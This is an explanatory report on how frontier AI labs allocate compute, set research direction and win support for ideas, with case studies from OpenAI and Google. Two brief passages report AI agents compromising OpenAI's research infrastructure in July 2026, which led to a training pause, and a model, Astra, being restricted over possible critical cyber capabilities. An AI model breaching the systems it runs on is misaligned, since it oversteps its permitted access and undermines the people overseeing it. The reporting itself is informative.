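# Social and organizational work inside frontier AI research labs

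## What organizational work does building a frontier model involve?

A frontier AI lab is a company or research group that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are the best known. The people in such a lab share one stock of computers and mostly build one family of models, so they have to decide whose idea gets tried, who waits, and what goes into the next model. Accounts of the labs usually focus on the technical work of thinking of improvements, writing code, running experiments and reading the results. The organizational work comes in four kinds: persuading colleagues, allocating computing power, coordinating teams and setting direction.

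The leading labs now intend to hand much of their research to AI systems, so it has become a practical question how much organizational work building a frontier model involves and whether that work needs people.

### Computing power and training runs

In AI, "compute" means computing power, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a training run fits those numbers to data. The largest runs use thousands of chips for weeks or months. Labs usually first train a model to predict text and other data (pre-training) and then refine it (post-training). Much of the refining is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well.

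The final training run, which produces the released model, uses a minority of a lab's research and development compute, at least at the few companies where outsiders can check. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, estimated this for OpenAI's 2024 compute, then found the same pattern at MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they prepared to go public. The rest of the compute went to experiments, generating artificial training data and basic research. Some of those experiments are "derisking runs", which prepare for the final run and which Epoch AI counts separately from it.

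Most of the research budget has no fixed use, so somebody has to divide it among teams. Chip time used for one team's experiment is unavailable to the others.

### From an idea to a released model

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the goal of much AI research is to get an improvement into one of the lab's core models. For example, a researcher might think of a better rule for updating a model's parameters during training.

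A researcher needs very little permission to start testing an idea. Noam Shazeer, one of the leaders of Google's Gemini models, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2025 that his dream is to wake up with an idea, code it and have first results within a day. He thought this was very achievable at small scale, where an experiment might run for an hour or two, according to his co-lead Jeff Dean. Coding has since become faster because researchers hand much of it to agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) describes agents as able to work alone for minutes or hours, using software tools and revising as they go.

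She does have to judge whether the idea is worth the day. Shazeer estimated that a brilliant idea that looks certain to work has about a 2% chance of working. Researchers use "research taste" to mean the ability to tell, before the evidence is in, which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. *TastyBench*, which tries to measure that ability in language models, includes choosing good projects as part of it. If she wants a colleague's help, or a manager's consent to drop something else, she has to persuade them on taste alone, since she has no results to show.

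When a researcher's first results look good and she wants a bigger test, the lab has to decide how much compute she gets and whose experiment waits. Shazeer complained on a podcast that everyone seems to want to run experiments at maximum scale, which he called "a human problem". Dean suggested setting up a version of the problem a thousandth of the size, vetting 100,000 ideas on it, and scaling up the promising ones. He said Google's researchers already work roughly this way, narrowing down ideas at small scale, testing the promising ones at medium scale and then in larger experiments, and adding a batch of the successful ones to the recipe for the next model.

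At this stage, researchers rely a good deal on results to persuade each other. "Reality is a great way to get people to agree," Shazeer said at Google's 2026 developer conference, in a conversation transcribed in The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*. Dean said that many people run small experiments and present what they found, and colleagues suggest combining the promising ones. Both men were discussing their own project on their own company's programme, so they had little reason to dwell on quarrels. Small experiments also can't settle everything, and the researcher encounters this limit when she tries to get her change into the main model.

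Each researcher's change to a frontier model has to work alongside everyone else's. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dean gave the example of a new way of updating parameters that might interact badly with a new way of handling video, though each helped when tested alone. Asked how often improvements fail to add up, Shazeer answered 50% of the time. Even a change that helps makes the code and the algorithm more complex, which slows the work and adds risk. Shazeer also said that every researcher wants their own inventions to go in.

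Somebody therefore has to reject work that its inventors can show is good. For reinforcement learning at OpenAI, that is the Post-Training Frontiers team. According to a job advert, *Software Engineer, RL Training Infra*, the team guides proposed changes towards the final run, decides which ones go in, and then monitors the run and scales it up. Our researcher has to convince that team, which has to fit her change together with dozens of others that different people wrote on different schedules (the number is a guess; OpenAI doesn't publish it).

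Once the main run starts, staff have to decide whether to let it continue, alter it or stop it. The largest runs happen only once each, so staff have no second run to compare with. Shazeer describes the method as putting a lot of brilliant people in a room and having them stare at the thing. Problems are harder to spot because neural networks tolerate errors so well. A bug, a bad batch of data or a faulty chip may make the model only slightly worse, so nobody notices. The cause of a problem can lie in any team's work, so the duties in OpenAI's advert range from hardware failures to numerical faults and require working closely with research, infrastructure and partner teams on tight timelines.

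The lab then has to decide whether the finished model is better than the last one, which is partly a matter of measurement and partly a negotiation. Logan Kilpatrick of Google DeepMind, hosting a conversation transcribed by The Transcript Desk, observed that adding a capability to a model often makes it worse at something else, and that developers then have to manage the trade-off. If coding scores rise and writing gets a little worse, someone has to decide which matters more. Oriol Vinyals, another Gemini leader, called evaluation incredibly hard. Test questions leak into training data, and users may not agree with the metrics.

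The lab's leadership decides whether to release a model. At OpenAI, people still decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. In July 2026, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy.

A lab's leaders also have to choose which paths to pursue. Before 2023, Google had two groups building very general models, DeepMind in London and another in California, eight time zones away. Dean wrote a half-page memo saying it was silly to split the company's ideas and compute this way. The two groups merged their efforts to create Gemini, which Dean said was organizationally complicated. In The Transcript Desk's transcript, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the fourth Gemini leader, contrasted this with AI research ten years earlier, which was more academic and where team organization wasn't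 the key element. A lab that trains one large model needs what this report calls a core roadmap, a short list of research bets that its leaders have agreed to fund and build into the main models.

### Epoch AI's list of research tasks

Estimating how much of this work AI can do requires a list of the tasks involved. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, by Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho, published by Epoch AI in June 2026, provides one. O\*NET is the US government's database of about 1,000 occupations and their tasks, which economists use to estimate how far automation might reach. Its closest entry to a frontier lab researcher, "Computer and Information Research Scientists", is far too coarse for this purpose. For example, the first task listed is to analyse problems in order to develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software".

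The three authors worked from existing literature and brainstorming, and arrived at more than sixty tasks in six categories. OpenAI, which has since used the scheme to classify what its researchers ask agents to do, glosses the categories like this:

- **Decide:** what to work on, what to continue, where to allocate
- **Design:** research ideas and engineering specifications
- **Build:** code and datasets
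- **Run:** training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models to users
- **Analyze:** experiments, models, deployment, outside work
- **Communicate:** findings, feedback, status, decisions

Each category has subcategories. "Run", for instance, is divided into monitoring runs, keeping the hardware healthy, and keeping the service reliable for users. Tasks were divided further when their parts were expected to be automated at very different times. Tasks that require taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a particular post-training recipe, were divided more finely.

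Direction and compute allocation sit plainly under "Decide". Coordination is spread about, some of it in "Run" and much of it in the status reports and feedback of "Communicate". Persuasion is the awkward one. It has no heading of its own, and although "Communicate" covers telling colleagues about a finding, getting them to give up compute because of it is a different achievement. Still, this scheme gives organizational work more room than the usual description of the field does. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, divide the process into four stages: having and prioritizing ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. Prioritizing is there, but communication gets no stage. (Kwon worked on both schemes, so they aren't independent attempts.)

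For every task the Epoch AI authors also rated how far they think current AI systems automate it:

| Rating | AI's part in the task |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | None; AI adds nothing |
| 1 | Marginal: handy for lookups, brainstorming or polishing a write-up |
| 2 | Assists: speeds up or improves parts, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates: does large chunks under close direction, while a person makes the calls and joins the pieces |
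| 4 | Leads: completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5 | Autonomous: does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

The paper calls its ratings quite subjective. They are three people's judgments of work that mostly happens out of public view. The scale also fits some tasks better than others. When an agent writes code at level 4, the human who approves it is doing a small part of the job. When an agent drafts a plan for dividing next month's compute and a research director approves it, the approval is arguably the job itself, because the teams needed a decision from someone whose decisions they accept. A 4 on an organizational task may therefore leave much more for people to do than a 4 on a coding task. The ratings also can't be added up to get a percentage of research automated, because a few tasks may delay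 all the others. The paper acknowledges that turning the list into a forecast would require knowing which tasks matter for a runaway acceleration.

They also warn that future AI systems might make progress in ways that don't resemble human research, in which case a list built from human workflows would "completely miss the action". This matters a good deal for organizational work. In their example, human researchers have to write memos that summarize key takeaways, but AI systems might not if they have other ways of sharing what they know.

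### Would automating research be enough?

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", its term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. It next aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which according to Fortune (2026) could set its own research questions. To get from the first to the second, OpenAI would have to automate work in the "Decide" category.

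Many forecasts hold that once AI systems can do AI research, they will build better AI systems, which will do the research faster, and so on, soon leading to AI capable of transforming the economy. *TastyBench* calls the automation of AI research one of the fastest paths to superintelligence. Chan and colleagues describe the mechanism more cautiously. Many copies of an automated researcher could work in parallel around the clock if there were enough compute to run them, but compute shortages and the difficulty of fitting AI into real organizations could weaken the effect. The forecasts are attractive partly because they seem to require AI to do only one job, AI research, rather than most human jobs. That research happens almost entirely on computers, and its most visible part is code, which AI systems are already very good at writing.

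People who forecast that AI research will be automated before other work disagree with their critics about how narrow a job AI research is. The evidence for these forecasts comes mostly from the technical side of the job. Chan and colleagues note that current benchmarks focus mainly on software engineering and leave out much of the rest, including how researchers generate and prioritize ideas. Epoch AI makes a similar criticism of measures of how long a task AI can complete, because adjusting a small model is very different from coordinating five projects at once with no clear criterion of success. If a lab can't improve its models without people who win over sceptics, settle competing claims on chips and coordinate many teams, then an AI that replaced the whole lab would need those abilities too. Such an AI could probably also do much of what managers do in other industries. In that case,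 AI research would not be automated before everything else, or at least the gap between the two would be shorter. The forecasters reply that much of this organizational work exists only because the researchers are human, and that it would disappear once AI replaced them.

In a middle case, AI systems would take over the experiments while people kept the organizational work. The lab would speed up, but its pace would be limited by how quickly people could make decisions. Similarly, OpenAI expects that as automation advances, the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the bottleneck.

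## How do labs decide which projects get computing power?

Even Google, which makes its own AI chips and supplies them to other companies, doesn't have enough for its own researchers. They have to queue for chips, Julia Love of Bloomberg reported in a May 2026 article republished in Advisor Perspectives. She quoted Sundar Pichai, who runs Google's parent company Alphabet, as saying, "We are compute constrained in the near term."

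Labs have tried at least three ways of dividing their computing power. Leaders can rank the projects, researchers can bid for chips in an internal market, or the company can give its flagship model what it needs first and share out the rest.

### OpenAI ranks its projects

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said in Core Memory's podcast interview *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025) that he and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, rank about 300 projects every one to two months. They go through a spreadsheet of the projects and try to understand each one as well as they can before ranking them. They use the ranking to help decide who gets chips and to show a research staff of about 500 what the company cares about. Chen thinks leaders should communicate priorities both in words and "through the way that we allocate compute".

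The ranking covers only research. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told the podcaster Matthew Berman in a 2025 interview that Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Fidji Simo, who was in charge of applications, set the split between research and products. He said the research leaders then divided research's share, and a small operations team found the chips, for example by taking them from projects that were winding down.

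Central ranking lets a lab put a lot of compute behind a few ideas, including ones that most of its researchers wouldn't have chosen. One example is OpenAI's early work on reasoning models, which think through a problem at length before answering. Chen called it a very unpopular bet at the time, since pre-training and post-training were both going well. He also said exploratory research gets more compute than training the finished model does, which fits Epoch AI's estimates. A lab that let its product teams allocate compute might find it hard to keep giving exploratory research the larger share.

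The weakness is that two people can't know 300 projects well, since even ten minutes on each would take 50 hours. They have to rely on what the teams tell them, and every team has a reason to make its project sound urgent and close to the core roadmap. Chen said people are "very creative" in the backroom deals they attempt to get chips, though he gave no examples. His interviewer compared the process to the meeting at the New York Times where everybody argues that their story belongs on page one. Chen agreed it was difficult and said the hardest calls were telling people that OpenAI couldn't fund their project right now.

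By June 2026 OpenAI had changed the method somewhat. In Latent Space's *OpenAI’s Research Playbook* (2026), Chen said that he and his colleagues now give "big swaths of compute" to a small number of large bets, perhaps three to five from each research organization. Managers also get flexible pools of compute, which they can use for anything they believe in or to adjust the allocations from above. Chen said he didn't like micromanaging them.

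He named pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment and post-training as the main areas. If each has three to five bets of its own, the leaders have nine to fifteen to follow closely, much more manageable than 300. They can also keep the roadmap stable while changing the order of the work and how much each part gets. Chen uses each round of allocation to check whether compute and people are in the highest-priority areas.

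The flexible pools probably redirect some of the lobbying from Chen to managers, since a researcher with a small, odd idea now has to interest her manager instead. A manager who knows her work can judge it better than someone reading one row of a spreadsheet, but he can also protect a weak project because he likes the people on it. Once the big bets have most of the chips, every team will want its project to count as part of one.

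### Google Brain ran a market

Google Brain, the California lab that Google merged with DeepMind in 2023, let its researchers pursue their own interests with very little supervision. Its way of sharing chips suited this freedom. Andrew Dai and Anna Goldie, two former Google researchers, told Bloomberg that each researcher received credits and spent them on chips in an internal system, where the price rose and fell with demand.

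A researcher who wanted to try something could check the price of chips and buy what she could afford, without persuading a director that the work was worthwhile. Her credits went further when few people wanted chips. This works well for small experiments, where a mistake wastes little and a manager's opinion isn't worth waiting for. The price also gives people a reason to put off work that can wait. When projects are ranked instead, that work is put off only if somebody thinks to ask whether it can wait.

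The credit system made large jobs hard to run. David Luan, who led Google's work on large language models for a year and was one of Brain's leaders, said in Latent Space's *Why Google failed to make GPT-3* that anyone who wanted to run a giant job had to convince 19 or 20 colleagues not to do any work. For example, if each researcher has ten credits and a chip costs one credit, a job that needs 200 chips uses up the credits of 20 people. If the job is big enough to push up the price, it needs credits from more than 20.

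Goldie said that some researchers pooled credits by using their teammates' credits while the teammates were asleep or on holiday. She remembered this fondly as a way to "bond together and make something happen". But pooling is also the obvious way to game a system meant to give everyone an equal claim, since a researcher with a lot of friends could use far more than her share, whatever the merits of her experiment. I doubt anyone at Google minded much when teammates were on holiday, since those credits would otherwise have gone unspent.

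Researchers still had to persuade others under the market, because large projects also relied on pooling. A researcher with a large idea had to convince twenty peers to give up some of their own work, whereas at OpenAI she would have had to convince two leaders.

Luan thinks this is why OpenAI beat Google to GPT-3, the large language model OpenAI released in 2020. He worked at OpenAI while it was scaling up the model, and he woke up every day worried that Google would get there first. Google had more than enough chips. Its researchers had invented the Transformer, the design GPT-3 uses, and Noam Shazeer was already giving talks about a model with a trillion parameters. Luan thinks Google should have given Shazeer half of its TPUs (the chips Google designs), and that it would then have destroyed OpenAI. He sees a research leader as something like a portfolio allocator, who gathers people around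 a few good ideas, moves resources to the ideas that work and disbands the other groups. He said Google didn't have the "muscle" to do this when he worked there.

Luan tells a good story, and he saw both companies, but he helped run the one that won, and nobody can check what Shazeer would have done with half the TPUs. A market can also handle large purchases if somebody issues one buyer many more credits. But then a leader has to decide who deserves them, which is roughly what Luan was asking for.

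### Gemini comes first at Google DeepMind

Since the merger, Google has given Gemini priority for computing power. Google DeepMind still keeps a pool of compute for individual researchers, according to Dai, but the pool shrinks whenever the company is training a large model, and researchers compete for what is left. In 2024, one large training run led Google to pause some research projects for about three months, and some people abandoned their work as a result.

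Google's lab also has to compete for chips with the company's search and cloud businesses. The cloud business had a backlog of more than $460 billion in contracted work. Oren Etzioni, an emeritus professor at the University of Washington, thought that a researcher with a speculative project was in a tough position against a paying customer.

Giving the flagship model priority has an advantage over the credit market because its team doesn't need twenty colleagues to give up computing power. Everyone at the lab also knows which project comes first, and a run that needs thousands of chips for months can keep them without a new argument every few weeks.

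Dai said that researchers who want more compute often choose short-term questions whose answers might go into the next version of Gemini, because leaders find such requests more sensible. Some of this is what the system is meant to encourage. But researchers can describe almost any project as useful to Gemini, and a project that would take three years loses out to one that sounds as if it will take three months. Tom McGrath, who left Google in 2023 and is now chief scientist at the interpretability company Goodfire, said that some researchers at top labs work on language models even though they are more interested in other things. Doing so can bring them compute, promotion and a share of the credit for the big training run, and they risk having no chips if they don't.

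Researchers can also get more computing power by threatening to leave. Goldie said that Google offered her more compute to stay. She left anyway and co-founded Ricursive Intelligence, which raised $335 million. She said the company found about as much computing power as Google had offered her, and that she no longer has to ask "like 10 layers above me for permission".

Dai's own case suggests what kind of worthwhile project may go without compute. In the summer of 2025 he photographed a board game and asked Gemini who was winning. Neither Gemini nor rival models could tell. He wanted to work on the problem, but after discussing it with colleagues he concluded that he would never get enough compute for it inside Google. He left to found Elorian, a startup that works on visual reasoning. Ioannis Antonoglou, who had worked on the Go-playing system AlphaGo and then on Gemini, thought Google was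 giving too little compute to post-training. He believed that reinforcement learning was the next frontier, and he left in 2024 to co-found ReflectionAI. Frontier labs now spend heavily on reinforcement learning, so he seems to have been right about the direction, though Google also moved that way.

Most of the named researchers in Bloomberg's account had left Google, and several had started companies that compete with it for staff and investors. They have a reason to say that talented people can't get chips there. Researchers who got the chips they requested would also be less likely to leave, start a company and complain about Google. Still, the researchers' accounts agree on how the system works, and Google hasn't disputed the 2024 pause in its published reply.

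Google replied that it has a "rigorous, ongoing process" for allocating compute to its most important priorities and balancing the needs of customers and users against long-term research. Pichai said that leaders focus on ensuring Google DeepMind can build cutting-edge models, because everything else the company does builds on them. That is a reasonable defence of putting Gemini first, but it does little for someone with an idea that isn't needed for Gemini yet.

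### OpenAI's promise of 20% for Superalignment

A lab can also try to spare a project from competing for compute by promising it a fixed share. OpenAI appeared to do this in July 2023, when it announced Superalignment, a team that would look for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist at the time, led the team with Jan Leike. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the compute it had obtained so far, to be used over four years. Leike called this "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

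Less than a year later, OpenAI disbanded the team. Six people familiar with the team's work all told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that it never received anything close to 20%. They spoke anonymously because they feared for their jobs, their shares in the company, or both.

At the time, OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter. The Superalignment team got its budget through this ordinary process, and it was far below the promised level. Between quarterly meetings, researchers could ask for "flex" compute, or extra chips for new projects. Leaders routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. The team of about 25 published some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a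 stronger one, but one source told Kahn that the compute shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

Part of the problem was that nobody had defined the promise. One source said the team never learned whether it meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years with most of the compute arriving in the fourth. Many people were also unsure what the 20% was a percentage of. Taken literally, the promise covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's supply then quadrupled, the promised amount would be 5% of the new total.

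According to *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, a summary of *The New Yorker*'s April 2026 investigation, the team's share of compute was between 1% and 2%, often on the oldest hardware. That is less than the 5% reading implies. A low early share would fit the reading in which most of the compute came at the end, but OpenAI disbanded the team before the end of the first year.

Office politics may have worsened the team's compute shortage. In November 2023 Sutskever, who sat on OpenAI's board, voted to fire Altman. Altman returned within days, and Sutskever never came back to work, though he didn't formally leave until May 2024. Five of Kahn's sources said the team had more trouble getting compute after this. Sutskever had been the only member with enough political capital to argue successfully for its allocation. One source disagreed, saying the shortage had been there from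 the start. Both could be true, but if the shortage did exist from the start, even a co-founder in good standing couldn't get the team the compute OpenAI had announced.

Leike resigned two days after Sutskever left. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes struggling for compute, and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". That September William Saunders, another former OpenAI employee, testified to the US Senate that the team's leaders and many of its key researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed (Saunders, 2024).

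OpenAI, McGrew and Murati didn't respond to Kahn's requests for comment. Altman and Brockman had already replied to Leike in public, thanking him, agreeing that OpenAI had to keep strengthening its safety work to match each new model, and arguing for rigorous testing of models under development. They also wrote that they were fine with delaying a release to meet their safety bar, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). Axios also reported that OpenAI was redistributing the team's work across the company. On the day Kahn's article appeared, OpenAI (2024) said in a safety update that this work had "always happened across OpenAI".

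That summer, five US senators asked OpenAI in a letter, published by Senator Schatz's office, whether it would keep the promise and, if not, what percentage of its compute was going to safety research. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, answered that OpenAI would continue to keep its promise of 20% for safety-related research over multiple years, BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported. Altman then posted that the commitment was for "safety efforts across the entire company", according to NDTV. Neither said how much compute OpenAI had used for safety so far.

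The 2023 wording partly supports this defence. OpenAI had written that it expected many teams to contribute, so the 20% wasn't strictly Superalignment's budget. But the announcement was about controlling superintelligent systems, and "safety efforts" is a much wider category that could include testing a chatbot before release. Leaders who rank projects are supposed to refuse some of them, and McGrew and Murati may have had good reasons for each refusal. The team couldn't use the public promise to secure chips, however, because it still had to win its case for them every quarter, like every other team.

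### Where the chips went when OpenAI restricted Astra

In August 2026 OpenAI had to take chips away from one of its most important models, and it published data on where they went. On 20 July, after AI agents compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI had shut down the service that runs its training jobs in isolated software environments, then brought it back with heavy restrictions. OpenAI did much less reinforcement learning while teams rebuilt their workflows.

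Preliminary evidence emerged on 7 August that Astra, a model then in development, might have critical cyber capabilities under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous abilities. OpenAI required researchers to run Astra only in higher-security environments. In the following week, the number of chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. The allocation to other model classes rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall.

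These percentages imply that the other classes initially had nearly three times Astra's allocation. Astra's share of the chips in the data therefore dropped from about a quarter to about a tenth, while the total shrank by only about 2%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* says the compute "moved rather than stopped".

OpenAI interprets the figures similarly. It says the pattern is consistent with researchers switching to other models, and mentions anecdotal reports of researchers finding new uses for chips they could no longer use on Astra. These changes happened within a week, while the ranking exercise takes place only every month or two, so managers or researchers probably made many of them themselves, as the flexible pools would allow.

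There are a few reasons to be careful with the 85%. The data cover one week and only some of OpenAI's reinforcement learning, so they leave out pre-training and the chips that serve customers. The starting point was also unusual, because most of the Astra runs between 20 July and 6 August tested safety and security improvements. Teams working on other models were still recovering from the July restrictions, so some of the 17.2% might have come back even if no one had restricted Astra.

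OpenAI may still have lost something from the restriction even though the chips stayed busy, because it had chosen to put them on Astra before 7 August and so presumably thought the alternatives were worth less. OpenAI concludes that a limit on one model will tend to send compute to other work in the same lab, so people who want to slow AI development should also think about what that work ought to be. A lab could, for instance, decide in advance that chips freed by a safety restriction go to safety research. OpenAI hasn't said how much of the compute that left Astra went to safety research.

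## How does an idea win support and enter a lab's plans?

Before a lab gives an idea many chips, someone with authority over the chips has to believe in it. Mark Chen said on Latent Space in June 2026 that engineers can rely on patterns that have worked before, whereas the way forward in research is often unclear. He said a good researcher needs taste, and then has to convince other people that her work is promising and integrate it into the core research roadmap. At OpenAI, staff, not agents, still judge which ideas and results to pursue, according to Fortune.

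### What convinces people

An early result helps most when few people know the researcher, because colleagues can believe the result without having to trust her. Chen said that OpenAI's leaders like to be convinced they are wrong, and that anyone can come to them with "cold hard evidence". He said many core parts of the roadmap started this way, with a researcher who believed strongly in something nobody was steering towards.

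Somebody still has to decide which results count. At OpenAI, Chen and Jakub Pachocki steer the choice of evals, the tests that measure what a model can do. Chen said that they need an eval for every capability they want, to show whether they have achieved it, and that getting everyone to agree on evals takes a lot of preparation. A researcher whose idea improves something that none of the lab's evals measure has no score to show when arguing for it.

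Chen said that OpenAI's research managers are often the people who did the best research earlier, so researchers take an idea seriously when one of these managers is convinced by it. He calls this top-down steering, though it depends at least as much on respect as on rank.

New researchers have no such record, and Chen thinks it usually takes six months to a year to see who will make a lot of impact. Until then, managers judge researchers partly by whether they would have had the same ideas themselves. This quickly finds people who share a good manager's taste, but it could easily miss someone who is right for reasons the manager doesn't see. Some of the researchers Chen considers OpenAI's best would look poor in most six-month reviews. He told Core Memory that they have a huge number of ideas, many of them bad, and come up with a phenomenal one just as he starts to wonder whether they are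 worth it.

An idea also has to fit the lab's priorities. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explains that since about 2017 the company has increasingly organized its research around a few very scalable directions, meaning methods that keep improving with more compute. He believes OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics research by focusing on it, but the company doesn't prioritize this because he considers automating AI research and alignment research more urgent. A researcher who proposed such a project could therefore convince everyone that it would work and still not get it onto the roadmap.

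Ideas that leaders accept can also wait for years. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, said in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* (2025) that his colleagues were working on models that could operate a computer before Anthropic's founders left OpenAI. One of the two people on that project went to Anthropic, and the other developed Operator, OpenAI's version. Both had to wait until models could handle images well enough.

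Once an idea is in the plan, managers have to persuade researchers to cooperate on it. McGrew said a manager sometimes has to ask someone to hand a project she cares about to a colleague, or to share the credit for a breakthrough that she could reach alone but that two or three people would reach sooner. He blamed academia for making this hard, since researchers arrive used to fighting over who will be first or last author. OpenAI tried listing itself as the first author of some papers, which worked for a time. McGrew never found a general solution. He thought a manager had to find out what each person wanted, give them that, and somehow make those arrangements fit together. He also thought none of this works if staff believe the manager is acting for his own benefit.

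### OpenAI's bet on reasoning models

OpenAI's reasoning models are the best-documented case of an unpopular idea becoming central to a lab's plans. McGrew explained that most people can multiply two five-digit numbers on paper but can't give the answer immediately, and that early language models had no equivalent of the paper. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Training text mostly records people's conclusions, not their thinking, so OpenAI used reinforcement learning to let the model learn for itself which steps helped. It released the first such model, o1, in September 2024.

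Chen said that colleagues naturally asked, "Why do something when you have a machine that works?" The question was reasonable because moving people or chips to reasoning took them away from pre-training and post-training, which already worked.

The doubters also had past research to support them. Shortly after o1's release, Noam Brown, who had built poker-playing AI before joining OpenAI, said in Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* that years of research had gone into the model and that much of that research hadn't panned out. Reinforcement learning had been fashionable from about 2015 to 2019, when it produced famous results in games. Then GPT-3 succeeded without it, and a lot of researchers switched away or lost faith. Even the people who built o1 had doubts. Ilge Akkaya, who had joined OpenAI to work on robots because she thought they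 were the way forward, said in the same discussion that reasoning was "definitely not obvious" to her for the longest time.

Chen credits Pachocki, Ilya Sutskever and others who had conviction about the idea for pushing it. Jerry Tworek, who led OpenAI's work on reasoning, remembers a handful of dreamers who believed in adding reinforcement learning to language models while everyone else was betting on bigger pre-training runs, according to an unofficial podcast summary, Stellar Moments' *Jerry Tworek* (2026).

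McGrew remembers less of a struggle. He said the roadmap was "fairly obvious internally" once OpenAI had trained GPT-3 in 2020. Researchers were already starting to experiment with giving models more computing time to answer, and they began developing reasoning properly in 2021. His account and Chen's could both be true if senior people agreed that reasoning would matter eventually, while much of the staff doubted that it deserved a large share of the chips yet. But McGrew was speaking in 2025, and hindsight may have made the roadmap seem more obvious than it was.

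According to TechCrunch's *Inside OpenAI’s quest to make AI do anything for you* (2025), Hunter Lightman joined OpenAI in 2022 and worked on a team called MathGen, which was teaching models to solve high school math competition problems while his colleagues launched ChatGPT. These problems suited a small team with an unfashionable idea because their definite answers provided clear evidence of whether a model had improved.

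In mid-2023, a project called RLSlow produced the first results that gave Pachocki confidence that OpenAI could scale up the training of reasoning models. He and a colleague spent that night at the office. According to his essay, they were thinking about how they would see machines meaningfully smarter than people in their lifetimes, rather than about benchmarks or products.

Lightman described what changed his own mind. The team had trained a model with the new method and a number of fixes, and it scored higher on math tests than any system they had built specially for math. They then read its chains of thought and found that, when it got stuck, the model wrote that something was wrong and that it should step back and find the right path. Lightman had waited a long time to see this and hadn't expected it from a system that only predicts the next piece of text. He gave no date, so it is unclear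 whether this was the RLSlow result.

The scores and transcripts together were stronger evidence than either alone, because a model can score well when its training problems resemble the test, and an impressive transcript can be luck. Here the scores had risen and the transcripts suggested why. The method was also simple. Brown said the team had spent a lot of time discussing how to make a model notice its mistakes. When they tried just letting it think for longer, as a baseline, the ability appeared. He took this as a clear sign that they could push the method further.

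Brown had been asking for something like this for a while. Lightman said all their early one-to-one meetings seemed to be about giving models more time to think. Several times during the project, Brown asked why they didn't let the model think for longer. They would try it, the model would improve, and Brown would look at them "kind of funny".

OpenAI's researchers then had to show progress before leaders would give them people and chips, according to All Global News, which carries what appears to be a reworded version of TechCrunch's article. Lightman said the company readily made o1 a priority once his team had presented its evidence. Chen remembers it taking longer. He said that even after the push began in earnest, it took a lot of steering to get the whole company behind reasoning as a fundamental bet. Perhaps Lightman was describing a few leaders, who could release chips after one good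 meeting, while Chen was describing hundreds of staff, who had been working on something else and needed longer to change direction.

OpenAI committed to a reasoning model before it knew that customers wanted one, but supporters had good evidence that the method worked and would scale. According to Tworek, as summarized in Stellar Moments' *Jerry Tworek on Why Static Models Will Never Be AGI* (2026), o1 was good at puzzles but not very practical, and real demand came only with o3, a later model that could use tools while it reasoned. McGrew said the team knew while training o1 that it wanted tool use, but needed about six more months to build it. Brown recalled a big internal debate before the launch about whether people would be disappointed, because o1 wasn't better than earlier models at everything.

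All of these accounts come from people whose bets succeeded. Podcasts rarely interview teams that spent years on an unpopular idea that turned out to be wrong. The interviews therefore can't show how often a stubborn minority is right, or whether OpenAI's leaders choose bets better than leaders elsewhere would. According to Chen's interview with Latent Space, failed bets at OpenAI still produce valuable write-ups. A few dozen of these write-ups would be much better evidence on both questions.

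The interviews are more useful on how the process went. People with different roles describe a small group, several failures, a striking result in mathematics, and then more resources. Some of what they admit doesn't flatter them, which is a reason to believe it. Lightman and Akkaya, for example, didn't claim that they had always known it would work.

### Getting permission to try

A researcher can get permission to test an idea well before most colleagues believe in it. Alex Wei, another member of MathGen, had a new technique that he thought could help a model win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for high school students. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* (2025), Brown said there was "a decent amount of skepticism" about the technique, but some people supported Wei and everybody felt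 he should have the freedom to explore it. When strong evidence started to appear, people were still a little sceptical, but more of them got excited.

Wei told Scientific American that the team had just seen its results improve a lot and wanted to make "a mad dash" for the gold. OpenAI's model reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

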